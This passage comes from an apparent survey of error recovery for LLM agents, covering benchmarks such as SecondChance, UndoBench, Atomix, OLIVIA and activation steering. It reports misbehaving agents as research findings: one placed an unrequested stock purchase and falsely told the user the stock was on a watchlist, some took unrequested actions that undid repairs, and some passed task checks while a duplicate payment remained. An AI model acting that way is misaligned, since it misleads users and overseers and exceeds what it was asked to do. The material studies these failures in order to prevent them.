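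Over all 120 runs, the named check raised task success from 52% to 73%. It recovered 25 runs and broke no correct ones, but only because the checks had flagged no correct runs, so the experiment did not test what the repair does to a correct run after a false alarm. The counts also match the batch that Dubey had inspected while writing the checks, so a new batch would probably contain a few more failures that the checks miss.

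In a second experiment, Dubey planted five kinds of fault in 25 live runs and let the statistical monitor start the repair. Rerunning fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had abandoned its goal, but it did not fix the other kinds of fault. If a tool is broken, the agent gets the same broken result again. Runs stuck in a loop still benefited because they ended at step 10 instead of step 30.

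### Errors that are still there

In Dubey's main experiment, deleting the text was enough to remove the mistake. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) studied the harder case, in which the wrong action has changed a database and the agent has to repair it. The researchers ran ten open-weight models on 487 tasks and looked for naturally occurring errors. A program compared every change with the task's reference solution, and a language model flagged doubtful cases for individual review. The researchers kept 129 errors: 38 from telecom and banking conversations in τ²-bench, 37 from BFCL, where scripted user requests change the state of an application, and 54 from AppWorld, which simulates personal apps such as payment services.

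For each error, the harness restored both the conversation and the database to the moment just after the wrong action. A model then took over with one of four levels of help:

- no help
- a notice that an earlier action was a mistake
- the notice and the location of the wrong action
- a repair plan describing what had changed, how to reverse it if a way was known, and when to involve the user

Twelve models produced 5,760 continuations in total. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, were not run on AppWorld. A complete recovery required the agent to correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. In conversations, the agent also had to achieve what the user wanted, follow the house rules, make no false claims and tell the user about the mistake.

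| Help | All models: error corrected | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice | 2.3% | 1.9% | 21% | 15% |
| Location | 2.3% | 1.7% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 10.5% | 5.0% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol, the best model, completed only 27% of recoveries even with a plan. The rates are low partly because only 57 of the 129 errors had a known working fix, which the researchers had carried out themselves before testing any model. On the fixable errors outside AppWorld, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan, but six of the twelve models completed less than 10%. Twelve of the 57 fixable errors were never corrected by any model.

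Agents that corrected an error often still failed to do what the user had asked. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected errors in ten τ²-bench conversations but completed the user's request in none of them, so none counted as a recovery. Other models admitted the error without correcting it. The small model gpt-oss-20b told the user about the mistake in 61% of its plan-assisted conversations with a fixable error but corrected none of the errors.

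GPT-6.1-sol often repaired the damage first and told the user afterwards, which the definition of complete recovery allows. A retailer might want the agent to ask before it changes the customer's account again. In a repeat of the τ²-bench test with three runs for each fixable error, GPT-6.1-sol completed 32 of 54 recoveries when it received the error's location. If the agent had to explain the error and get the user's agreement first, only two of those would count. With a plan that told it to ask first, it completed 44 recoveries, and 43 would still count under the stricter rule.

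### Successful runs with the error still in place

In AppWorld, 84 continuations passed the benchmark's test of task success, but 40 of them left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Even with a repair plan, 14 of the 32 successful runs did not repair the damage. The task tests evidently don't cover every unwanted change. Similarly, a test that checks for a refund of 40 euros in the order record would pass even if the agent had sent 60 first and 40 later.

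Some of the 40 may be less serious than they sound. The researchers individually reviewed only 27 of the 129 errors and accepted the rest after automatic screening, so a few could be harmless alternatives to the reference solution. Still, a duplicate payment is clearly a mistake, and an operator who measured only task success would miss it.

Agents also undid some of their own repairs. With a plan, they did so in 13 of the 84 BFCL runs that had corrected the error at some point, 4 of 58 in τ²-bench and 1 of 26 in AppWorld. In the ten BFCL cases that involved open-weight models, the agent undid the correction by doing something the user had not requested, and nine of those runs ended with the error back in place.

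Agents also undid repairs they had not made themselves. In a control experiment on 18 BFCL errors, the harness made the correction and added it to the conversation, but the agents still undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. One possible reason is that the old mistake is still in the conversation. If so, deleting the faulty passage after repairing the database could help, but Dokme and colleagues did not test that.

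### Errors with no way back

For 15 of the 129 errors, the researchers proved from the environment's code that no available operation could restore the correct state. In one BFCL run, the user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order to buy one share at a price of 100 and told the user the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it, and its order counter only goes up, so the agent couldn't restore the original order book after placing the order.

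In this benchmark, a mistake is "unfixable" if the agent can't restore the exact earlier state. Many businesses wouldn't need that standard, and it explains part of the low recovery rate. A real customer would probably be satisfied with compensation, such as the agent cancelling the order and admitting the mistake. For the kettle, repaying 20 euros would settle the matter even though the bank statement would show two transfers.

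A single wrong action can make exact restoration impossible. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 of the BFCL errors through the rest of their original runs. In nine, a fix existed just before the wrong action but not just after it, so these errors have to be stopped before the action is executed. Another 14 were still fixable at the end of the run, and the remaining seven were unclear.

Better recovery methods can't undo irreversible steps. *AquaMend* (2026) presents a recovery method for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. The method rechecks the agent's assumptions and rolls back only where necessary. It recovered 99.9% of 4,900 episodes in which every step was reversible. In 1,200 episodes with irreversible steps, it recovered 50.0% and handed over the rest. An idealised comparison method also recovered 50.0% of these episodes.

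### When a short hint is enough

Naming a failed check nearly tripled the recovery rate in Dubey's experiment, while a notice or the location of the error made almost no difference in SecondChance. The work left for the agent can explain the difference. Dubey's rollback removed the wrong total, so the agent only had to redo the last part of the task more carefully. In SecondChance, the wrong entry was still in the database. The agent had to work out what had changed, find an operation to reverse it, carry it out without damaging anything else and then finish the original task.

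The two studies also used different models, tasks and hints, so the comparison alone doesn't prove this explanation. The control experiment on the 18 BFCL errors gives better evidence because it stays within one benchmark. When the harness repaired the database itself, task success rose by 44 percentage points over runs without help (95% confidence interval 30 to 60). Part of this gain is automatic, since BFCL fails any run that ends in the wrong state, but it means the agents could finish at least 44% of the tasks once the harness had made the repair.

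Telling the agents exactly which corrective calls to make, but leaving them to make the calls themselves, helped much less. Compared with the ordinary repair plan, it increased corrections by 14 percentage points but complete recoveries by only 3, and the 3-point increase could be due to chance.

A strong model can sometimes use a short hint even when the error is still there. In τ²-bench, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 24% of errors without help, 29% with a notice of the error and 37% with its location. The other eleven models corrected none in any of these conditions. An operator should therefore have the harness reverse a wrong change where it can, and ask the agent to redo only the decision. If the agent has to make the repair, it needs a full plan, and someone has to check the result in the database.

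### When nobody knows whether the payment went out

A harness can also cause damage by repeating an action that already worked. Suppose the agent sends the correct 40 euros and the connection breaks before the bank's confirmation arrives. The lost confirmation is a tool failure, but sending the money again without checking whether the first payment went through would be a wrong decision.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested this situation on 12 workflows, including subscription payments, wire transfers and database changes. Each run had a matching run without the fault, which showed whether the agent could do the task at all. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks without the fault. They completed 46.7% of those same tasks with the fault, across three recovery methods. When the harness retried the call up to three times, 53.3% of the runs produced a duplicate effect, such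 as a second payment.

Newer models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered 21.1% of the tasks it could otherwise do and caused duplicates in 65.6% of its runs. This suggests the retry procedure matters more than the model's general ability.

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the harness repeats a call. If the bank has already processed a call with that label, it does not process the call again. The harness should compute the key, because an agent might generate a new one on the second try. In UndoBench, keys prevented every duplicate at the three services that supported them, but six others had no protection against repeated calls. When Sah and colleagues added support for keys to all 12 workflows, recovery by the two newer models, Gemini and GLM-5.2, rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates.

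If a service doesn't support keys, the harness can check whether the action has taken effect before it tries again. How well this works depends on when the fault occurs. The table shows the share of tasks that the two newer models recovered on four workflows, counting only tasks they could complete when no fault occurred.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Change made, confirmation lost |
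|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Idempotency keys, where supported | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Look up, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

If a fault occurs before the change, retrying is harmless because nothing has happened yet. A fault halfway through is the hardest to correct, since neither the old plan nor a fresh start fits the system's current state. Checking that state solved one of the four workflows, where the agent could see that a new cloud service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. In another, Git, which tracks versions of files, could not continue because the interrupted operation had left a lock file behind. The agent needs both a way to see the half-finished state and an operation that can repair it.

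UndoBench doesn't measure how well agents undo wrong actions, despite its name. Sah and colleagues left checkpoints out of the comparison because they could not take a snapshot of a remote payment service, and left out compensating actions because they had no prepared reverse operations.

Idempotency keys don't solve the kettle problem either. In UndoBench, the harness computes the key from the task, the tool and the values in the call. A refund of 60 euros and a corrected refund of 40 therefore have different keys, and the bank would pay both. If the retailer computed the key from the order number alone, the bank would block the second payment, but the customer would still have 20 euros too much.

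### Holding actions back until the end

The harness can avoid many of these problems by delaying actions. Databases do this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task. The task's effects become final only if the run meets the required conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls them back or compensates for them.

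*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that treats actions differently according to whether it can reverse or delay them. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation e-mail. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, possibly for a fee. It holds back the e-mail and tells the agent it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the e-mail. If everything succeeds, it sends the e-mail.

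In the kettle example, the harness would queue both the refund and the confirmation. Before releasing them, it would check the 60 euros against the current returns rule and find the mistake. It could then discard both, return the conversation to the search results and tell the agent which check failed. Nothing would have reached the bank, so the retailer's situation would match the favourable one in Dubey's experiment, where a short hint has a good chance of working.

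Mohammadi and colleagues tested the queue with e-mails that should never be sent, for example because a step had failed or the agent had abandoned the plan. In 500 trials, Atomix released none of them. A system that relied on compensation released 400, since no later action can recall an e-mail, and one that restored a checkpoint and tried again released 200. All three delivered all 500 valid e-mails. But Atomix depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately labelled the e-mail as an ordinary action, it released 300 of the 500 invalid e-mails.

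Atomix's advantage over ordinary checkpoints is less clear for reversible actions. It completed 17 of 30 retail tasks from τ-bench without leaving duplicates or other residue when each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying completed 16, and the other methods completed at most 7%.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar queue with a private copy of the agent's files. The agent edits the copy, and Cordon transfers the changes to the real files only after checking the run as a whole. Undoing local changes took a median of about 4 milliseconds. Checking the whole run can catch problems that no single action reveals, such as a message to colleagues that summarises a log containing a secret key. In 45 workflows designed to contain a violation of this kind, Cordon stopped all 45, methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and running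 the agent normally stopped none. The researchers built these workflows to show what separate checks miss, so Cordon's advantage would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

A queue only gives the operator time to find a mistake. Atomix doesn't itself verify that a refund is correct, but the operator can attach a check that runs before the release. Without a check based on the current returns rule, Atomix would still send the 60 euros, but at the end of the run instead of in the middle.

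Delaying an action also creates a problem for the agent, which receives a note that the action is queued instead of a real result. The note is enough for a confirmation e-mail, but an agent that needs the bank's response to choose its next step can't wait until the end of the run to get it.

Even a correct release can fail partway, because Atomix sends irreversible actions one after another and no software outside the bank and the mail server can force both to succeed together. The retailer should release the refund first and the e-mail only after the bank has confirmed the refund, because a late e-mail does less harm than one confirming a refund that never arrives.

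## Can a small added component change what a frozen model chooses?

A failed check can make the agent choose again, but it may well choose the same refund of 60 euros. Some methods therefore change the choice without adding any text for the agent to read. One of them, a separate scorer, needs only a few proposed actions, so it also works with a rented model. The others require the operator to read the model's internal state, alter it, or attach extra weights.

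### Picking among several proposals

A second sample may be better than the first, and Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bel*, make use of this with agents that tap and type on phones, web pages and desktops. At every step they take the agent's default action (its choice with randomness switched off) and eight random samples. They draw each proposed tap as a red circle on its own copy of the screenshot, and a separate commercial model, Jev, estimates the probability that the action is right. The best-scoring alternative replaces the default only if

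p_default < τ and p_best - p_default ≥ m

The threshold τ prevents a switch when the default already looks good, and the margin m prevents a switch for a tiny advantage. Fan and colleagues choose both numbers using recorded steps, without any training. The table shows the percentage of steps that each of three agents got right, averaged over six sets of recorded tasks.

| Who picks the action | GUI-R1-3B | GUI-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
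|---|---|---|---|
| The agent (default action) | 60.7 | 65.4 | 46.7 |
| Majority vote of the nine proposals | 61.5 | 65.5 | 48.3 |
| GUI-Critic-R1, a critic trained for such steps | 61.9 | 66.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B as an untrained judge | 62.8 | 66.8 | 54.3 |
| Bel | 65.4 | 68.2 | 58.8 |

A few points per step can matter over a whole task. If a task had five independent steps, GUI-R1-3B would complete it 8% of the time by itself and 12% of the time with Bel. Fan and colleagues also ran two other agents live on Android tasks and small web tasks, and Bel significantly increased the share of completed tasks for both. The live result is stronger evidence because a wrong tap in a recorded task doesn't affect the next step.

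The effect depends heavily on the scorer. On another set of recorded web tasks, Bel raised GUI-R1-3B's success per step from 38.0% to 50.8%, while a verifier trained to judge clicks lowered it to 35.9%. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) reports that simulated household agents benefited more from a verifier trained for the job than from an untrained one. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains a scorer to predict the chance of eventual success after each action, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that such trained scorers often fail on new tasks. The latter paper derives a score without further training by comparing a model after reinforcement learning with an earlier reference version of it.

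A scorer can pick only from the actions that the agent proposes. After reading last year's returns page, the retail agent might propose a refund of 60 euros all nine times, and a majority vote would confirm it. If one of the nine proposals was to open the current page, a scorer with information about the spring rule could choose it, but a scorer without that information would probably still choose the refund.

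Scores can also come from experience. In *Actions Should EARN Their Credit*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026) let an agent repeatedly attempt the same text game or simulated task, and they make actions that led to high scores more probable. They point out that this can trap the agent, because an action that reliably leads to a mediocre score keeps getting more credit. Their method therefore reduces the credit for scores the agent has already reached several times. It had the best or joint-best final score in 31 of 33 settings.

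### OLIVIA: a decision layer that learns from feedback

In *OLIVIA*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the part of the model that picks a tool. Their agent alternates between writing a thought and choosing a tool. Just before the choice, the model's last layer holds a list of numbers, the hidden state u, which reflects the task and everything the agent has done so far. Normally the model multiplies u by fixed weights to score each possible next word. OLIVIA scores only the available tools, using weights it can adjust after every choice.

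Statisticians call this problem a contextual bandit. A learner sees a situation, picks one option and finds out only how good that option was. If it always picked the option that currently looks best, it might never discover a better one. OLIVIA therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty and chooses the tool a with the highest score:

score(a) = θ_a · u + α √(uᵀ A_a⁻¹ u), where θ_a = A_a⁻¹ b_a

The first term is the estimated value of the tool in this situation. The second is large if OLIVIA has rarely tried the tool in similar situations, and α sets how much that counts. The matrix A_a records the situations in which OLIVIA chose the tool, and b_a records the feedback. At the start, A_a is the identity matrix and b_a is the model's own numerical representation of the tool's name, so the first choices depend on what the model already associates with that name. After each choice, OLIVIA receives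 feedback r, which is 1 for a right tool and 0 for a wrong one, and updates only the chosen tool:

A_a ← A_a + u uᵀ and b_a ← b_a + r u

One bad result can reverse a choice, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, u = 1, and α is 0.2. The agent can issue the refund, where b starts at 0.6, or open the current returns page, where b starts at 0.5. A is 1 for both.

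| | Issue the refund | Open the current page |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 0.6/1 + 0.2/√1 = 0.80 | 0.5/1 + 0.2/√1 = 0.70 |
| After feedback of 0 for the refund | 0.6/2 + 0.2/√2 = 0.44 | 0.70 |

The agent issues the refund the first time but opens the page the next time it is in the same situation, because the feedback lowered the refund's estimated value from 0.6 to 0.3 and the refund's bonus also shrank. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, so the feedback would have a strong effect in similar situations and little effect in very different ones.

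Yu and colleagues tested OLIVIA on four collections of tool-use tasks. For each task, they used the F1 score to compare the agent's chosen tools with a reference list. ReAct is the unchanged agent. CLIN also learns during deployment, but by writing notes that the agent reads in later tasks.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B: ReAct | CLIN | OLIVIA | Mistral 7B: ReAct | CLIN | OLIVIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
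| ToolBench | 0.520 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.394 | 0.420 |
| TaskBench | 0.174 | 0.211 | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| TaskBench-MM | 0.162 | 0.170 | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.207 |
| BFCL | 0.272 | 0.307 | 0.366 | 0.281 | 0.324 | 0.352 |

OLIVIA beat the unchanged agent in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 on average, and it beat CLIN in seven, by 0.03 on average. The scores are still low. They measure only whether the agent picked the right tools, so an agent that chose the refund tool but entered the wrong amount could get full marks.

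OLIVIA takes a while to learn. In the third task of one run, the agent had to create a short web link, and OLIVIA chose six tools unrelated to links, several of them for finding films. When the task came up again as number 935, it chose three unrelated tools and then all three right ones. At first, the layer could make worse choices than the unchanged agent because it starts from little more than the tools' names.

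The update needs no training run. It takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the hidden state's length, but Yu and colleagues do not report a measured delay. Memory could be a problem with many tools. Mistral 7B has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so each tool's matrix has 16.8 million entries and takes 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision. A hundred tools would need 6.7 gigabytes.

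### Why OLIVIA would not fix the refund

OLIVIA assumes that the agent chooses from a short list of actions. The retailer's agent has few enough tools for that, but its mistake is in the refund amount, and OLIVIA doesn't choose the values in a tool call. It could help only indirectly, by learning to open the current returns page before issuing a refund.

It also needs prompt and reliable feedback, which the retailer doesn't have. In the experiments, the reference list showed after every choice whether the tool was right. In the shop, the accounts department may find an overpayment weeks later, if at all. Late feedback is much less useful. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, OLIVIA reached an F1 of 0.536 with feedback after every step and 0.323 with feedback only at the end of each task. If the retailer had code that could recognise a wrong refund at once, it could simply use that code to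 block the payment.

Access to the hidden state is a third requirement, and a retailer that rents its model won't have it.

When OLIVIA tries an uncertain tool on a benchmark, it does no harm, but in a shop it could mean sending money to find out whether that was right. OLIVIA also never reduces the weight of old feedback. Suppose that in the invented example, the agent had issued 20 correct refunds before the rule changed in spring. The refund's A would be 21 and its b 20.6, giving a score of 1.02. It would then take 11 wrong refunds, each with prompt negative feedback, to bring the score below the 0.70 for opening the page.

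### Shifting the model's activations

Activation steering changes a network's activations while it is producing its output. In the usual method, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of examples, such as runs with and without a certain behaviour, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. The difference is a steering vector v, which they add to the activations h in one layer:

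h_new = h + α v

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, used steering vectors to reduce unnecessary tool calls in five open models. They added the vector only when the model was about to name its next kind of step, such as reasoning or searching. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average number of tool calls per mathematics problem fell from 1.93 to 0.35, and accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.3%. On questions that required current information, calls fell from 2.05 to 1.50 and accuracy from 56% to 45%.

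The opposite intervention increased tool use but made the answers worse. Llama called tools 3.87 times per question about current information, and its accuracy was 44%. Steering apparently controlled whether the model called a tool without improving its judgement of when it needed one. Some of the lost accuracy may instead be due to the prompts, because the steered models used a different format from the one Chen and colleagues describe for the unsteered baseline.

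The effect seems to carry over to multi-step agents. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that a vector derived from simple requests still worked with new tasks and interfaces, including τ²-Bench. In the kettle case, though, increasing tool use could make the agent either search again or issue the refund sooner, since both are tool calls. A vector for the search tool alone might avoid this, because Chen and colleagues found largely separate internal patterns for different tools.

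In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) compute a new vector for each task instead of using one for every task. They look up similar past tasks and contrast the activations from successful and failed runs, or from useful and useless steps within a failed run. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four multi-step benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3. Giving the agent written workflows from past tasks worked slightly better (37.9), and combining the two worked best (41.9).

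In the same tests, a fixed vector raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on household tasks from 39.6% to 47.0% but lowered its score on the shopping benchmark WebShop from 46.3 to 20.7. Bas (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours, such as personality traits and writing styles, and found that as the vector's strength increased, the desired trait became stronger and then weaker. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a vector can work on some inputs and have the reverse effect on others. The emergent misalignment in its title is a more serious side effect, in which a narrow change leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

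One remedy is to steer only when necessary. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026), a paper on steering cooperating agents back to their assigned roles, warns that steering constantly can disturb behaviour that needed no correction. It describes earlier methods that check the activations for signs of the unwanted behaviour before steering. The probe that Xu and colleagues used as an alarm could trigger steering in this way, but its false alarms would cause unnecessary steering.

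### Extra weights trained during a run

An operator who holds the weights can also train a small addition to them. The usual form is a LoRA adapter, two narrow matrices B and A whose product is added to a large weight matrix W:

W_new = W + B A

A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 66,000 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The original weights do not change.

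In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) try to keep an agent from forgetting what it has found out during a long run. They give each run its own adapter and delete it when the run ends. After every five steps, they train the adapter to predict the agent's latest message, the latest observation or a summary of progress. The training uses no feedback on whether the agent is doing well.

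This can backfire if the agent is stuck, because it then trains on its own repetitions and becomes more likely to repeat them. Wang and colleagues therefore give less weight to phrases that occurred in earlier training texts. If a phrase has occurred f times before, the weight of its words is

w = max(0.05, 1 / (1 + f))

A phrase that has already appeared three times counts a quarter as much as a new one. On ALFWorld's household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 50.7% of runs without training, 53.1% with ordinary training and 55.7% when repeated phrases counted less. On software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, the larger Qwen3.5-27B improved from 57.8% to 62.7%. The gains were small for models that were too weak for the task or already stable. Running 140 household tasks took 28.3 minutes instead of 14.6, even though separate processors did the training.

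Qwen3.5-9B had a higher success rate when Wang and colleagues trained the adapter on summaries (54.3%) than when they put the summaries in the model's prompt (49.3%).

The method is a poor fit for the kettle refund. If the agent has just opened last year's returns page, its latest observation is the old rule, and the training would make the model more likely to reproduce it.

### Where adaptation becomes retraining

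An adapter that lasts for one run changes how the agent treats one customer, but if the operator keeps it, every later customer gets a slightly different model. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapter that carried over from each task to the next, using 109 tasks from four environments, and compared two ways of training it. GRPO makes 16 attempts at a task and strengthens whatever the better ones did. SDPO trains the model to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing a successful attempt or feedback.

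| What Qwen3.5-9B kept from earlier tasks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Adapter trained with SDPO | 27.1% |
| Adapter trained with GRPO | 37.0% |
| Successful attempts, shown as text | 49.4% |
| Successful attempts and the GRPO adapter | 51.6% |

Text helped far more than training. The additional 2.2 points from GRPO could be chance, but GRPO improved the average with all four ways of choosing which attempts to show. The records suggest that it helped by restoring some of the checks on the current task that the agent often skipped when it had old attempts to copy from. As a side effect, SDPO lowered success on AppWorld from 57.7% to 44.8%. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) likewise found no single update method that worked broadly, and trains another policy to decide when and how to update.

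*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes deployment and training as two ends of a continuum. A practical dividing line is whether a change to the model's weights outlasts the run. GRPO is also an ordinary training method, and here it needed a grader and 16 attempts at the same task. A shop can't attempt a real refund 16 times. Persistent updates also carry the usual risk of a model forgetting old skills. *Learning from Trials and Errors*, a 2026 study of robots and other embodied agents, uses half of the examples in its updates to preserve earlier behaviour.

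The operator can remove any of these components, but some of their effects remain.

| Component | What it can change | What remains after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Which proposed action the harness carries out | Actions already taken |
| OLIVIA's decision layer | Which tool the agent uses, in later runs too | Actions already taken |
| Steering vector | Anything the model writes while it is active | Actions, and text still in the trajectory |
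| Adapter for one run | Anything the model writes in that run | Actions, and text still in the trajectory |
| Adapter kept between runs | Anything the model writes from then on | The same, possibly in many runs |

Deleting a permanent adapter also deletes everything useful it has learned, so the operator needs saved versions to return to. If the adapter changes after every customer, testing will always be at least one version behind.

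## How does one correction prevent the next failure?

Once someone has caught the 60-euro refund, the customer with the opened kettle gets the right amount. But the correction doesn't change the frozen model, so the agent may make the same mistake with the next opened kettle. To prevent that, the retailer has to store the correction outside the model.

| Where the retailer keeps the correction | What it might store | Effect on the next opened kettle |
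|---|---|---|
| Playbook | "If a search returns several versions of a rule, open the current one." | The agent opens the right page if it sees the lesson in time and follows it |
| House rules or task knowledge | The spring rule, with last year's page removed | The agent can find only the right rule |
| Harness code | A check that blocks refunds until the agent has opened the current page | No refund goes out before the agent has looked |

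A check in the harness leaves less to the agent's judgement than a lesson in a playbook does, but a faulty check can do more damage. It can hold up every refund, whereas an agent may ignore a bad lesson.

### Lessons that appear only after a failure

Sentry keeps its lessons in a playbook that the agent normally doesn't see. If the agent proposes a malformed action, Sentry has the agent rewrite it and stores nothing. If the agent gets stuck or makes unsupported claims, Sentry's judge names the type of failure and adds labels such as "repetition" or "hallucination". Sentry then looks for lessons with the same type and at least one label in common. It ranks them by the number of shared labels and includes at most five in its advice for the agent's next step.

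One lesson in the WebShop playbook is to buy an item once its page shows that it fits the request. Sentry would show this lesson to an agent that keeps browsing after finding such an item, but not to one that is still looking for one. Sentry adds a new lesson only if it checks the next ten rounds and finds that the agent has recovered.

Ji and colleagues compared Sentry with four systems that intervene but store no lessons, including Wink. The comparison used 100 tasks each from WebShop, AppWorld and Mind2Web Replay, plus 50 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. In Mind2Web Replay, the agent must reproduce a recorded series of steps on web pages and can try again after a wrong step. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, served as both agent and monitor.

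| System | WebShop, average reward | AppWorld, checks passed | SWE-bench Lite, bugs fixed | Mind2Web Replay, steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.170 | 25.6% | 20% | 42.0% |
| AgentGuard (fixed rules) | 0.258 | 25.1% | 22% | 45.0% |
| AgentForesight (auditor) | 0.168 | 24.2% | 24% | 43.0% |
| AgentFixer (validators) | 0.171 | 26.7% | 22% | 68.7% |
| Wink | 0.264 | 27.6% | 18% | 37.0% |
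| Sentry | 0.468 | 38.5% | 30% | 73.6% |

The team ran the competing systems itself, all on the same model, which puts some of them at a disadvantage. AgentForesight's auditor owed its accuracy to special training, but here the team used an ordinary Qwen3.5-9B as the auditor. With a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, Sentry also came first on both benchmarks tested with it, scoring 0.531 on WebShop, compared with 0.273 for the best competitor, and 81.5% on Mind2Web Replay, compared with 75.3%.

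Stored lessons account for more than half of the improvement on WebShop. When Ji and colleagues kept the playbook empty, the average reward was 0.295. The lessons also helped with new tasks. In a separate test on 50 tasks, a fixed playbook from 50 other tasks raised the reward from 0.251 to 0.364, and the reward reached 0.495 when Sentry kept adding lessons during the test. This last increase is surprisingly large for a playbook that already covered 50 tasks, and part of it may come from lessons that Sentry learned and reused within the same run.

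The 200 copied runs give the best evidence that Sentry's advice caused the recoveries. From the same starting point, 60.5% of the copies with advice recovered, compared with 33.5% of those without. The final score was better with advice in 74 pairs, equal in 101 and worse in 25. Some pairs would have differed by chance, so the net advantage of 49 pairs is more informative than either count alone. The comparison tests all of Sentry's advice, including its general instructions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the stored lessons.

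Sentry would be of limited use for the kettle refund. An agent that relies on last year's page is neither stuck nor inventing anything, so the judge may find no failure. Even if Sentry caught the mistake once and stored a good lesson, the lesson would make the next repair more likely to work but wouldn't prevent the next mistake, because the agent would see it only after the judge had noticed a similar mistake with another customer.

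### Lessons that stay in view

An agent that is given a lesson before it starts a task can avoid the mistake altogether. ACE (agentic context engineering) revises a playbook of advice after each task and gives the agent advice from it before the next. ReasoningBank similarly extracts lessons from successful and failed runs and gives the agent the relevant ones at the start of each task.

Such methods need no trigger and can pass on what worked as well as what failed. In the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, records of successful attempts helped an agent far more than training did. Both methods also did better than the unaided agent in Ji and colleagues' tests, where each method had 50 tasks to learn from and 50 others to solve.

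| What the agent had | WebShop, average reward | Mind2Web Replay, steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 0.186 | 42.1% |
| ReasoningBank | 0.250 | 48.3% |
| ACE | 0.335 | 56.2% |
| ACE without its failure lessons | 0.391 | 64.3% |
| Sentry | 0.495 | 72.9% |
| ACE and Sentry | 0.555 | 78.9% |

Removing the lessons about failures improved ACE's results on both benchmarks. According to Ji and colleagues, this is because such lessons apply only in certain situations. If the agent always sees a lesson such as "broaden the search when it finds nothing", it has to decide at every step whether the lesson applies, and it often decides wrongly. In one WebShop run, an agent with ACE's recovery rules found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

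A second experiment compared two versions of Sentry that differed only in whether the agent could always see the whole playbook. Both versions retrieved lessons from the same fixed playbook after a failure. Keeping the playbook visible lowered the WebShop reward from 0.364 to 0.296 and the share of completed steps on Mind2Web Replay from 65.1% to 59.9%. These lower scores were still better than those without any playbook (0.251 and 53.3%).

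These findings come from one small model limited to 384 tokens (word pieces) per reply. An agent that uses them all considering a long list of lessons may have none left for its action, so a larger model or a higher limit could reduce the harm. Poorly run baselines are a less likely explanation for ACE's results, because two of Sentry's four authors also worked on ACE.

Keeping all advice in view can still help. Even without failure lessons, ACE's playbook more than doubled the unaided agent's WebShop reward, and combining ACE with Sentry worked best. A retailer could likewise keep some lessons in view and show others only when needed. The deduction for opened goods matters for every return, so it belongs in the agent's standing instructions. The agent needs advice about failed help-page searches only when a search fails.

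### Correcting what the agent works from

A playbook leaves last year's returns page in place. The retailer could instead correct the information the agent consults. *ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans its tasks using a graph of operations, such as booking a hotel. Each operation has conditions that must hold first, expected effects and a cost. If a booking fails because the company's card is blocked on certain dates, Anneal can add "the card is not blocked" to the conditions for booking. Every later plan that includes a booking must then meet that condition.

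A language model proposes the change, but it can only add a condition, refine an effect or update the format of a tool call. Software then scores the proposal, with each part between 0 and 1:

score = 0.40 · plausibility + 0.25 · consistency + 0.25 · utility - 0.10 · risk

Plausibility comes from the language model's word probabilities. Consistency means that the change doesn't contradict the existing rules, and utility depends on how many similar past failures the change would have prevented. The score drops slightly if the evaluation takes too long. A change needs a score of only 0.18, which it reaches if it is consistent and harmless, even if it has no other merit. But by default, changes that score below 0.5 also need a person's approval.

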